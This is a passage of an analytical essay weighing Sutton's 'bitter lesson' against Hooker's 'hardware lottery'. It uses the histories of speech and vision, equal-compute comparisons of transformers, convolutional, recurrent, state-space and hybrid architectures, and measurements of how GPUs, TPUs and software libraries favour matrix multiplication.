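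Sutton's account of the later history of speech recognition is better supported. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* describes a move from rules of thumb to detailed statistical methods, starting in the mid-1970s. Linguists and AI experts had doubted that such simple models could represent language, but by 1992 a hidden Markov system, Sphinx-II, had the highest accuracy in DARPA's tests. Huang, Baker and Reddy consider the statistical approach, supported by computing power and large amounts of data, the most important driver of progress. After 2010, deep neural networks took over part of the task. Researchers then returned to rawer forms of the audio signal, because the networks learned better features from it than people had designed.

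The first successful deep networks for speech recognition kept some of the older structure, since they learned to recognise states that earlier hidden Markov systems had defined. Researchers removed built-in human knowledge from speech recognition gradually, and what remained at each stage was useful.

### Computer vision and Brooks's reply

Sutton discusses vision in only a few sentences. Early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and later ones used SIFT, a hand-designed way to describe the pattern around distinctive points in an image. He writes that modern networks use none of these methods.

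The best-known turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features such as SIFT. Such a large gap, on a test that neither team had designed, is strong evidence for learned features. It is weaker evidence against built-in knowledge in general, because AlexNet's convolutions built in an assumption about images. Vision transformers later dropped much of that assumption.

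The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He accepted that learning had replaced some kinds of hand engineering, but his first objection was that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People design the network so that it recognises an object anywhere in the picture, choose the training procedure, and assemble huge collections of labelled examples. In his view, labelling an image builds in knowledge just as surely as writing a rule does. He called it "sleight of hand" to describe the result as success without human input.

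Brooks also thought that networks lacked knowledge they needed. One network, trained for self-driving cars, classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He wrote that no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and perceive an object's colour correctly in different lighting. He wanted researchers to judge a method by all the resources it requires, including electricity, data and the work of designing it.

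AlphaGo Zero's 1,200 points from better network design support Brooks's view that human ingenuity went into designing the network. But they don't refute Sutton, since designing his meta-methods takes ingenuity too. The type of network that brought the first 600 points came from image recognition and worked for Go, chess and shogi, while Deep Blue's rule about rooks was useless outside chess. Ingenuity spent on general methods helps again on each new problem, and that difference matters more to Sutton's argument than the total amount of human effort.

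Brooks identified a real gap in Sutton's essay when he pointed to labels, which are harder to dismiss because a million labelled photographs contain a million human judgements about the task. Sutton could answer that people who label a photograph of a cat usually can't explain how they recognised it, so labels don't limit a system to what researchers understand. They may still limit it to what people can do, though, as records of human games did in Go.

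Brooks also came close to Hooker's argument a year before she published it. He warned that special-purpose chips would lock hardware into particular network structures, so that each new problem would require a new chip. That was too pessimistic about chips built for matrix multiplication, since the same TPUs already ran all three of AlphaZero's games.

### The long wait for neural networks

Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, so training can adjust all the weights at once. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and its reinvention to 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks appeared in 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989. She says deep networks took another three decades to gain wide acceptance in the field.

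The length of the delay depends on the starting date. It was 23 years from 1989, when the main components had been combined, to AlexNet in 2012. The delay in earlier decades is harder to attribute to hardware, because most researchers did not know about backpropagation, which others had to reinvent twice.

Neural networks were useful even on the computers of the time. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained small convolutional networks on ordinary computers, and banks were using them to read cheques in the 1990s. Hooker's claim that it simply wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs is therefore too strong, but researchers could not afford to train large networks on large photographs with CPUs.

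The Connection Machine of 1985 had up to 65,536 very simple processors working in parallel. Japan's government ran the Fifth Generation project for a decade from 1982 to develop parallel computers for logic programming. Hooker says that these projects and a machine called the Ring Array Processor favoured languages such as LISP and Prolog and suited neural networks poorly.

This is misleading for two of Hooker's examples. *Network Learning on the Connection Machine* (1987) describes how Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg implemented backpropagation on that machine and used it to train NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Researchers in Berkeley built the Ring Array Processor specifically for neural networks, to train speech recognisers. Some people in the field therefore had parallel hardware that could run their method, but it wasn't cheap and didn't keep improving.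 Hooker's argument is stronger when she makes this economic point herself. She says that the specialised machines had no consumer market, and that the Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ended.

The history of symbolic AI counts against the hardware lottery as a complete explanation. Symbolic AI had the field's preferred programming languages, machines designed around them and a national project in Japan, yet it still lost its lead. Supporters of the hardware lottery explanation could reply that the special machines were short-lived and that general-purpose processors soon outran them. But those processors also ran logic programs well, so bad luck with hardware does not convincingly explain the decline.

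Hooker's argument about software is also weak. She says that neural network researchers had no clearly suitable language until Matlab in 1992, and no good set of tools until Lush and Torch arrived in 2002. But Fortran had handled tables of numbers since the 1950s, and a basic neural network takes only a few pages of code. Lush was itself a dialect of LISP. The lack of a suitable language can hardly explain a delay of two decades, though better tools surely saved time and attracted newcomers.

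The evidence about graphics chips (GPUs) is stronger. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used one to run a network that found text in images, about 20 times as fast as on a CPU. Two years later Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard at Microsoft used a GPU to speed up convolutional networks for reading documents about fourfold. Both teams had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, which let ordinary programs use its GPUs, and in 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported speed-ups of up to 70 times for training one kind of deep network.

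AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two GPUs made for video games.

Hooker compares a 2012 Google network that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 CPU cores with a system that did the same a year later using two CPU cores and four GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, by Adam Coates and colleagues, describes the second system. They trained a network of about the same size, with one billion parameters, in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. The correct total is therefore 12 GPUs, and Hooker seems to have counted only one machine. Three machines is still far fewer than Google's thousand, but the reduction did not come from the chips alone. Coates and colleagues also used specially written software and much faster connections between machines.

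Other GPU speed-ups call for similar caution, because many came from comparing carefully written GPU code with ordinary CPU code. In 2010 a team at Intel, which sold CPUs, tuned 14 programs for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average.

### Data, training techniques and video games

The delay has two main rival explanations. One is that researchers had too little labelled data. ImageNet appeared only in 2009, and a network of AlexNet's size would have memorised a small collection of photographs instead of learning from it. The other is that they trained networks badly. Poor starting weights and unsuitable functions between layers made deep networks learn slowly or not at all, and AlexNet used newer techniques that reduced these problems. In his lectures, Hinton has blamed all of these, along with slow computers.

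One experiment suggests that old techniques could work well with enough computation. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation to read handwritten digits. They used GPUs, many layers and a stream of slightly distorted copies of the training images, and reached an error rate of 0.35%, the best result on that test at the time. The distorted copies also made up for a shortage of data. The result favours Hooker's explanation, but recognising digits is much easier than recognising objects in photographs, and nobody has shown that the methods of 1989 would have been enough for the harder task.

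It may be a mistake to look for a single cause, since Hooker's own Anna Karenina principle holds that success requires several conditions to be met at once. GPUs would have achieved little without ImageNet, which would have been too slow to train on without them. Hardware also influenced the other two factors, techniques and data. Faster machines let researchers try more techniques, and cheap digital cameras and the internet supplied ImageNet's photographs.

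We can roughly estimate how long the delay would have lasted without video games by calculating when CPUs would have caught up with GPUs. If CPUs had kept improving at their earlier rate of 50% a year, they would have needed nine years to close the 35-fold gap that Thompson and colleagues estimated for 2012. At 20% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would have needed nearly twenty. Using Intel's estimate of a 2.5-fold gap instead, they would have needed about two years at the faster rate and five at the slower one.

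Somebody who already believed in deep networks, however, could have bought the computation instead of waiting. If one GPU did the work of 35 CPUs, AlexNet's two GPUs did the work of about 70 CPUs for six days. Dividing work among many processors wastes some of their capacity. Deep Blue used only about a tenth of its capacity, and at that efficiency the work would have required about 700 processors, which a large company could still have afforded. Google was using 16,000 cores for one network in the same year as AlexNet.

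Cheap GPUs probably mattered most in overcoming doubt that the approach would work. They let a small university group run an experiment that few managers would have funded on a large cluster, and the result persuaded others. Without a games market, film studios and engineers would still have bought some graphics hardware, but far less of it and at higher prices. A delay of perhaps five to ten years seems more likely than one of several decades, but this is a guess based on a few uncertain ratios.

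### The limits of case histories

Sutton and Hooker both chose their cases knowing which methods had won. Sutton's list omits the physics problems that Nielsen mentions, where built-in symmetries help enormously, and projects that used a lot of computation and achieved little. Hooker looks for promising ideas that lacked suitable hardware. Ideas that had suitable hardware and still failed would be just as informative, and she doesn't count symbolic AI as one. A fair test would choose methods from, say, 1985 without regard to their later success and follow all of them.

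Sutton's four cases are also less independent than they look. AlphaGo Zero's network design came from image recognition, and researchers at the University of Toronto did pioneering work on deep learning for both speech and images. By 2012 these fields were using the same techniques and the same kind of chip, so their results are closer to one success spreading than to several separate confirmations of the bitter lesson.

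We cannot observe how AI would have developed without the games industry and the GPUs built for it. The closest evidence comes from speech recognition, where statistical methods replaced hand-written rules during the 1980s and 1990s. They did so on general-purpose processors, long before anyone trained a neural network on a GPU. Learning has therefore beaten rules on two very different kinds of hardware, but deep neural networks have overtaken other learning methods only once, after GPUs arrived.

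## Experiments that train rival architectures with equal compute

Researchers can train a winning architecture and its rivals today with equal compute and compare the results. If the winner performs clearly better, it probably won on its merits. If the rivals perform about as well, timing, software or money contributed to its success. Researchers have run such experiments for image recognition and language, and most have found smaller differences than the transformer's dominance would suggest.

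### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Convolutional networks led computer vision for most of the decade after AlexNet. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has to learn from data some of what is built into a convolutional network.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) describes the first large comparison, between seven convolutional networks of a type called ResNet, six vision transformers and five hybrids, all trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of images. The transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute as the ResNets to reach the same accuracy. The hybrids, which put a transformer on top of a ResNet, did slightly better than pure transformers when trained with little compute, but this advantage vanished in larger models. This matches Sutton's prediction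 that the advantage of built-in knowledge disappears as compute grows.

However, the ResNets were an old design, and newer convolutional networks did better. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced one that matched or beat similarly sized Swin transformers, a popular kind of vision transformer. The new network also processed images slightly faster.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then tried a convolutional network called NFNet with far more compute. They trained it on about 4 billion labelled images, adjusting only simple settings such as the learning rate, and then trained it further on ImageNet. They compared its accuracy with published results for vision transformers, and its cost in core-hours (one core of a TPU running for one hour):

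| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours on TPU-v3 | Core-hours on the newer TPU-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 250,000 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 210,000 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 230,000 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | over 500,000 | 280,000 |

(The paper prints NFNet's TPU-v3 figure as 250, evidently meaning 250,000.)

Smith and colleagues write that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The training hours fit Hooker's explanation better. NFNet needed the fewest hours of the four networks on the newer chip, but more than two of the three transformers on the older one. Smith and colleagues had optimised NFNet for the newer chip, so a change of one generation in Google's chips was enough to change the order. However, the networks that changed places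 were within about 20% of each other, and the hours are rough estimates from typical training speeds.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Smith and colleagues did not train the transformers themselves, and the transformers had learned from a somewhat smaller set of images. Every network scored near 90% accuracy on ImageNet, so the test may also be too easy to reveal a difference.

The result also fits the bitter lesson less neatly than they suggest. On Sutton's account, the assumption built into convolution should have held NFNet back as compute grew, but it didn't at the budgets they tried. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that a mixture of convolution and attention almost matched an earlier NFNet with half the training time, so convolution was still useful at a scale where the 2020 experiment would have suggested dropping it.

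Later comparisons of vision networks are smaller or less direct. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) measures how closely networks' internal activity matches that of primate brains. Convolutional networks started out closer, but training on large datasets reduced the differences. This is only weak support, because resemblance to a brain is a different measure from accuracy. In *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), vision transformers with a form of attention that needs less compute followed much the same scaling law as ordinary ones across three model sizes.

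### Rankings that change with scale

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures for language. They trained over 100 models, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, for 524,288 steps each on the same web text. They then fine-tuned the models on tests of language understanding and, for each architecture, fitted a line relating results to the number of operations.

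The standard transformer had the steepest line for text prediction, with a slope of 0.54. These slopes use a different scale from the exponents in the earlier model, so only their order matters here. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search designed, had a slope of 0.44. It predicted text slightly better than the standard transformer at the smallest size and clearly worse at the largest, despite using more operations there. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute, had a slope of 0.25. Some designs scored worse on the language tests as they grew.

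A steeper line did not always mean lower error. The MoS-Transformer had a lower slope than the standard Transformer but beat it at all five sizes, although the largest MoS-Transformer used nearly twice as many operations. These results don't show which of the two would do better beyond the range tested.

The study is seriously limited because it gave the models equal numbers of training steps rather than equal compute, and generally enlarged the rivals by rules developed for transformers. The Switch Transformer shows how much the method of enlargement can matter. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides part of each layer into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for any one word. Its slope was 0.23, among the worst, but Tay and colleagues warn that they enlarged it badly. A laboratory that trusted the slope would have dropped mixtures of experts, which have since become common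 in large language models.

Tay and colleagues conclude that new architectures are risky at large scale, and suggest this may be why most leading language models stayed close to the original transformer. A laboratory about to spend millions on one training run can reasonably choose a design that others have already scaled, without believing it is the best.

### Recurrent and state-space models

A transformer's attention layers compare each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network updates a fixed-size summary with each token, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also keep a fixed-size summary. The original LSTM, a recurrent network, scaled worse than the transformer in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, but newer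 related architectures can train on all positions of a text in parallel.

The xLSTM is one rival to the transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs of xLSTMs and transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest run used 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At every compute budget the xLSTM had the lower loss, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token. When each model was the best size for its budget, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss. The xLSTM did better at a given budget because its operations for combining words take less compute, which left more for a larger network.

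That advantage depends on the length of the training texts, because attention uses relatively little compute on shorter ones. Most of the runs used texts of 8,192 tokens. Beck and colleagues measured only loss, and their transformer followed the design of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Some of them work for NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM.

A low loss can hide a specific weakness, as Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, found. Working mostly at Meta, they trained five kinds of model with about a billion parameters and 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP each. They averaged accuracy over several short tests, then fine-tuned the models to answer trivia questions and to summarise government reports:

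| Architecture | Loss | Average accuracy | Trivia questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 52.0% | 51.9 | 20.6 |
| Transformer with mostly short-range attention | 2.724 | 53.8% | 52.0 | 18.9 |
| Mamba | 2.736 | 53.5% | 36.5 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0% | 51.7 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid, mixed within layers | 2.709 | 54.9% | 51.0 | 20.8 |

Mamba had a lower loss than the transformer but did much worse on tasks that require finding details in a long text, likely because its fixed-size summary of the text cannot keep everything. The hybrids, which had attention in only two of 13 layers, largely avoided the problem.

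The order of the first and third rows also depends on whether the models get equal data or equal compute. When both trained on the same 60 billion tokens, the transformer had a slightly lower loss (2.750 against 2.758). But Mamba needed 18% fewer operations per token, so with equal operations it could train on 73 billion tokens, and its loss was then lower than the transformer's.

The losses in the table span a range of 0.041. For the better hybrid, 22% more compute reduced the loss by 0.019, so its lead over the transformer is equivalent to a roughly 1.5-fold increase in compute. At the 4.1-fold annual growth used earlier, compute increases by that much in three or four months. Turning the models into mixtures of experts reduced the loss by 0.08 or more in each of the four architectures tested this way, about twice the range across all five architectures. For a laboratory with a billion-parameter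 model, adding experts would have mattered more than choosing between attention and Mamba.

### Hybrids at larger scale

The best large test of a hybrid is *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), by Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and collaborating institutions. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, with a kind of recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. They trained this hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, over 500 times the compute used in Meta's comparison.

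The hybrid matched the transformer's loss with 35% fewer training tokens and matched its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so the hybrid also needed less chip time.

The two training runs were not identical. The hybrid had slightly more parameters, and its second stage of training used larger batches and differently filtered data. At the end of the first stage, it was worse than the transformer at code and general questions, and it caught up only later. Its largest reported gain was 14 points on a test with very long texts, but that version handled word positions differently from the transformer. With the transformer's method, the gain was 6 points.

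Merrill and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison on smaller models, with 35 measurements for each architecture and the same data and settings for all. They could not distinguish the scaling exponents of the hybrid and the transformer. When they fixed the exponents at a common value of 0.22, the hybrid's coefficient for data was about 12% lower. With so small an exponent, a 12% difference in that part of the error means that the hybrid needs about 1.8 times less data to bring it down to the same level:

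$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

Architectures can therefore have almost equal loss on a graph and still differ noticeably in how much training they need to reach a given loss. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is weaker. Merrill and colleagues project that the saving in tokens would rise from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but they fitted their curves to models with at most about 1 billion. Even at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the uncertainty range for the difference in loss includes zero.

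Companies have reached different conclusions. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, compared a hybrid with a full-attention model under the same training recipe. The hybrid did better on every task tested, including a harder version of MMLU, on which it scored 51.0 against 47.2. Moonshot AI was testing its own design, but it was confident enough in the result to use a hybrid for its largest model. *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that model, which is open-weight and has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company lists 69 layers that use the less compute-intensive attention and 24 that use full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 are also hybrids.

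At its release in July 2026, Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models but trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. That gap is weak evidence about hybrids, because data, budgets and later training also differed, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their architectures. Moonshot AI claims that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but the company changed several things besides attention, so that figure doesn't isolate attention's effect.

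MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer, instead returned to full attention for its M2 model after using a hybrid. According to Haohai Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team devised a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether other weaknesses remained. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes the company's next design, which uses sparse attention, where each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones.

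MiniMax's experience is a reason to be cautious about every small-scale tie above, including those measured by loss. It is weak evidence that hybrids fail in general, because Kimi K3 uses a different recurrent design and drew on another year of research.

### Operations, hours and money

Most of these comparisons give each architecture an equal number of operations, which researchers can calculate without running anything. But laboratories pay for chips by the hour, and an architecture poorly suited to the chips takes longer to perform the same number of operations. These comparisons therefore leave out the disadvantage that Hooker describes.

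In the results of Tay and colleagues, for example, the large version of one rival, the Universal Transformer, needed 20% fewer operations per step than the large standard transformer but completed only 1.6 steps a second, compared with 3.6. It therefore performed operations at about 36% of the transformer's rate, a hardware penalty of about 2.8 times that a graph of error against operations does not show.

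Poor software can have the same effect. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a modified transformer that uses 1.7 to 2 times as many operations per token as a standard one. Training time rose by a larger factor because the attention kernels were not well optimised. The paper plots results against operations and reports GPU-hours separately. This is a fair way to present a new idea, since the operation count suggests how long training could take with good software, while GPU-hours show how long it takes now.

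The penalty can also be close to zero. Bae and colleagues found that their hybrids' savings in operations turned almost directly into shorter training times on Nvidia's H200 chips. The hybrids used Mamba 2, whose designers had already rewritten its calculations as matrix multiplications to suit GPUs. Merrill and colleagues adjusted the shape of their recurrent layers until the hybrid trained as fast as Olmo 3. But Sun reports that many such layers leave much of a GPU idle while it waits for data from memory, unless engineers optimise them heavily.

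Architectures trained for equal hours can still differ in cost, because developers have to write kernels for them and serve users after training ends. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer stores 512 MiB of intermediate results, while each of Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers stores about 1 MiB. This is a large saving for a company that serves many long conversations at once, and it could justify using a hybrid that only matched a transformer in training. Writing kernels is also getting cheaper. Moonshot AI says that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development.

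The experiments also don't correct for the years of tuning that transformers have already had. Researchers usually train a rival with the transformer's settings, data and training methods, whether or not they suit it, so the results probably understate what the rival could do. But a rival's inventors have an incentive to tune their own design more carefully than the transformer, which would bias the results the other way, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

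### Why a near tie supports both sides

If convolutional networks and vision transformers reach the same accuracy with the same compute, the field could have kept using either one. The same goes for language if an xLSTM or a hybrid can match a transformer. Something other than final quality must then have settled the choice, perhaps good kernels or which design researchers scaled first, and that would favour contingency as the explanation.

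Sutton's supporters can instead argue from the same result that if quite different designs perform about equally well, compute contributed far more than design did. Smith and colleagues take this view.

Both readings can be correct, since one concerns which architecture won and the other how capable the winner became. Merrill and colleagues could not tell the exponents apart, which corresponds to the case in the earlier model where two error curves never cross, so hardware and software can decide the winner. But the loss from picking the less efficient architecture is modest. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, about six months of growth makes up for a twofold difference in efficiency, and most of the differences measured here are smaller.

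Each reading is also too strong if applied to architectures in general. Smith and colleagues limit their conclusion to "sensibly designed" models, and several of the architectures that Tay and colleagues tried did not scale well. Learning which designs are sensible took researchers a good deal of work. But the choice of architecture was also less open than the losses suggest, because models without attention did badly at retrieving details. The strongest hybrids keep full attention in about a quarter of their layers. Some form of attention therefore seems hard to avoid, though its use in every layer looks more like a historical accident.

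These experiments barely address Hooker's larger worry, which is about methods that GPUs run badly. Researchers tested Mamba and the xLSTM at large scale after the designers had made them efficient on GPUs. A method that is hard to adapt in this way has no results at 7 billion parameters to compare.

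## Measurements of how chips and software favour some methods

Engineers can measure how much a chip or its software slows a method by timing the same method on different chips or with better software. These measurements show that moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic.

### Why accelerators suit matrix multiplication

A GPU keeps most of its data in a large memory next to the chip and copies pieces into small, fast memories on the chip. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. The large memory delivers up to 2 terabytes a second and the on-chip memory about 19, but the on-chip memory holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processors.

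Arithmetic has sped up more than memory has. The newer H100 can do about 295 matrix-multiplication operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, according to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026). To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program has to do a few hundred operations on each byte it fetches.

Large matrix multiplications do this easily. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations. If each number occupies two bytes and crosses from the large memory only once, the chip moves $6n^2$ bytes for the two inputs and the result, so the number of operations per byte is

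$$\frac{2n^3}{6n^2} = \frac{n}{3}$$

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices with $n = 4{,}096$ takes about 1,365 operations per byte moved, so arithmetic limits the speed. Adding the same matrices moves just as many bytes but takes only $n^2$ operations, or one for every six bytes, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Dao and colleagues classify most operations other than large matrix multiplications and convolutions as memory-bound in this way.

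Chip designers have widened the gap by adding units that only multiply small matrices. Tri Dao noted in his 2023 paper on FlashAttention-2 that an A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second in matrix multiplication, but only 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second outside it. By that comparison, operations outside matrix multiplication take 16 times as long.

Software adds to the advantage. In an article for the computer architecture group SIGARCH, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the common practice of turning a problem into a chain of matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of work on fast matrix code.

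### Recurrent networks and transformers

A simple recurrent network computes its state $h_t$ from the previous state and the current token $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

The chip can compute $U x_t$ for every position at once, but it has to multiply by $W$ one step at a time, 1,000 times for a text of 1,000 tokens. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that backpropagation must also go step by step, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

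Each step also leaves most of the chip's computing capacity unused. Multiplying $W$ by a single vector takes two operations per weight, and each weight occupies two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it fetches when it could do 295. Training on 300 texts at once would raise this to about 300, because the chip would use each weight for all 300 texts every time it fetched it. But long texts use a lot of memory, which limits how many the chip can process together.

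The transformer's designers dropped recurrence partly because its sequential nature "precludes parallelization within training examples" (Vaswani et al., 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). A transformer multiplies its weights by all the positions in a text at once. Its attention layers then compare every position with every other, which is another matrix multiplication. The number of sequential steps stays the same however long the text is.

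Vaswani and colleagues also compared how much arithmetic the layers need. For a text of $n$ tokens, each represented by $d$ values, an attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer on the order of $n d^2$. Attention needs fewer operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$, as it usually was in their translation experiments, where the texts were single sentences and $d$ was at least 512. Recurrence needs fewer on long documents, where $n$ is larger than $d$.

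The available software directly influenced how the Transformer scores the relevance of one token to another. Two methods were common. Additive attention runs a small neural network on each pair of tokens, while dot-product attention multiplies their vectors together. The two take a similar number of operations in theory, but dot-product attention was chosen because it ran much faster with optimised matrix code. Additive attention gave better results when the vectors had many entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the dot products of such vectors became very large, which slowed learning, so they divided the scores by the square root of the number of entries in each vector.

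Speed may not be the only reason the transformer won. Attention connects any two positions directly, whereas a recurrent network has to pass information through every position between them. That direct connection would help on any chip. The smaller transformer also beat Google's recurrent translation system, 27.3 to 24.6 on a standard measure of translation quality, with about a seventh of the operations. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated the operations from training time, the number of GPUs and each GPU's typical speed, so the one-seventh figure measures chip time and depends partly on the hardware.

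### Capsule networks

Hooker takes the capsule network, an example of an idea that accelerators run badly, from *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019). Each unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a small group of numbers that can describe both whether a part of an object is present and how it is oriented. Lower capsules predict the outputs of higher ones, and the network strengthens the connections whose predictions agree.

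Barham and Isard, who worked at Google, had two poor options for running capsules on accelerators. The first was to have a compiler search for a new kernel. One compiler took about 17 minutes to find code faster than a hand-tuned version, but a full model needs many kernels, and the compilers were unreliable. On an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching still left the code eight times too slow. The second option, which was easier and performed best, was to rearrange the data so that existing kernels could process it. This meant copying about a hundred times as much data as the calculation needed.

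In their abstract, Barham and Isard blamed a cycle between hardware and software. Accelerators work best with software built around a few large, heavily optimised kernels, and programming tools are then designed on the assumption that programs will use those kernels.

This is good evidence that the penalty existed in 2019, but it doesn't show whether capsules were good enough to succeed without it. Their best-known results were on small images such as handwritten digits, and a method can be both poorly suited to the hardware and worse than its rivals. The vision transformer, which also departed from convolutional networks, appeared a year later and spread quickly. Hooker's argument would predict its success because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, but it also had strong results at large scale, which capsules never had.

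### Moving code between chips

Most researchers never write a kernel. They call functions from a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX and expect them to work on any supported chip. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested that expectation. Its co-authors include Hooker and Neil Thompson, whose estimates of GPU speed-ups appear above. The team took the 20 most-used functions in each library and about 50 others of varying popularity, and ran each library's own tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU.

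| Library | Failed at least partly on the GPU | Failed at least partly on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among functions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Functions most often failed because nobody had written the operation for that chip. Of the PyTorch functions that did work, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long.

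The largest figures are a poor guide to how fast a real model would train. The tests were tiny, and Mince and colleagues mention that TPU software recompiles a function when the size of its input changes. A small sort that takes nearly a second probably spends most of that time compiling or moving data, and a long training run would do much of that work only once. PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution, which took 46 milliseconds on the GPU, slowed by only about half on the TPU. JAX, which Google built with TPUs in mind, ran most functions faster than PyTorch on the same TPU. Most of PyTorch's slowdown therefore came from its software rather than the chip, and later versions may have removed some of it.

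The study supports Hooker's point that software ties researchers to particular chips. It gives less support to the idea that unusual methods suffer most, because a researcher with a conventional idea and the wrong library would have had much the same trouble. Mince and colleagues expected popular functions to move between chips more easily, but PyTorch's 20 most-used functions had a 46% failure rate on the TPU, slightly higher than the rest of the sample.

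### FlashAttention and Mamba

Programmers can sometimes remove a penalty by reorganising a calculation without changing its result. A standard attention program computes a table with a score for every pair of tokens, writes it to the large memory, and reads it back to apply the softmax, a function that turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. It then writes the weights to the large memory and reads them back to compute the output.

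FlashAttention avoids most of this traffic by working on small blocks that fit in the on-chip memory. The softmax of one score depends on every other score in its row, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row and corrects its earlier results whenever a new block changes them. During training, it recomputes the scores when it needs them again, because that is faster than fetching them.

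Dao and colleagues timed standard attention and FlashAttention on an A100. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but cut memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. At 2 terabytes a second, moving standard attention's 40.3 gigabytes would alone take about 20 milliseconds.

Researchers had proposed many approximations of attention that need far fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues observed that many of them saved no time in practice and never became popular. FlashAttention, their faster kernel for exact attention, made the approximations even less competitive. It was faster than every approximation they tested on texts of up to 512 tokens, and some approximations became faster only beyond about 1,000 tokens.

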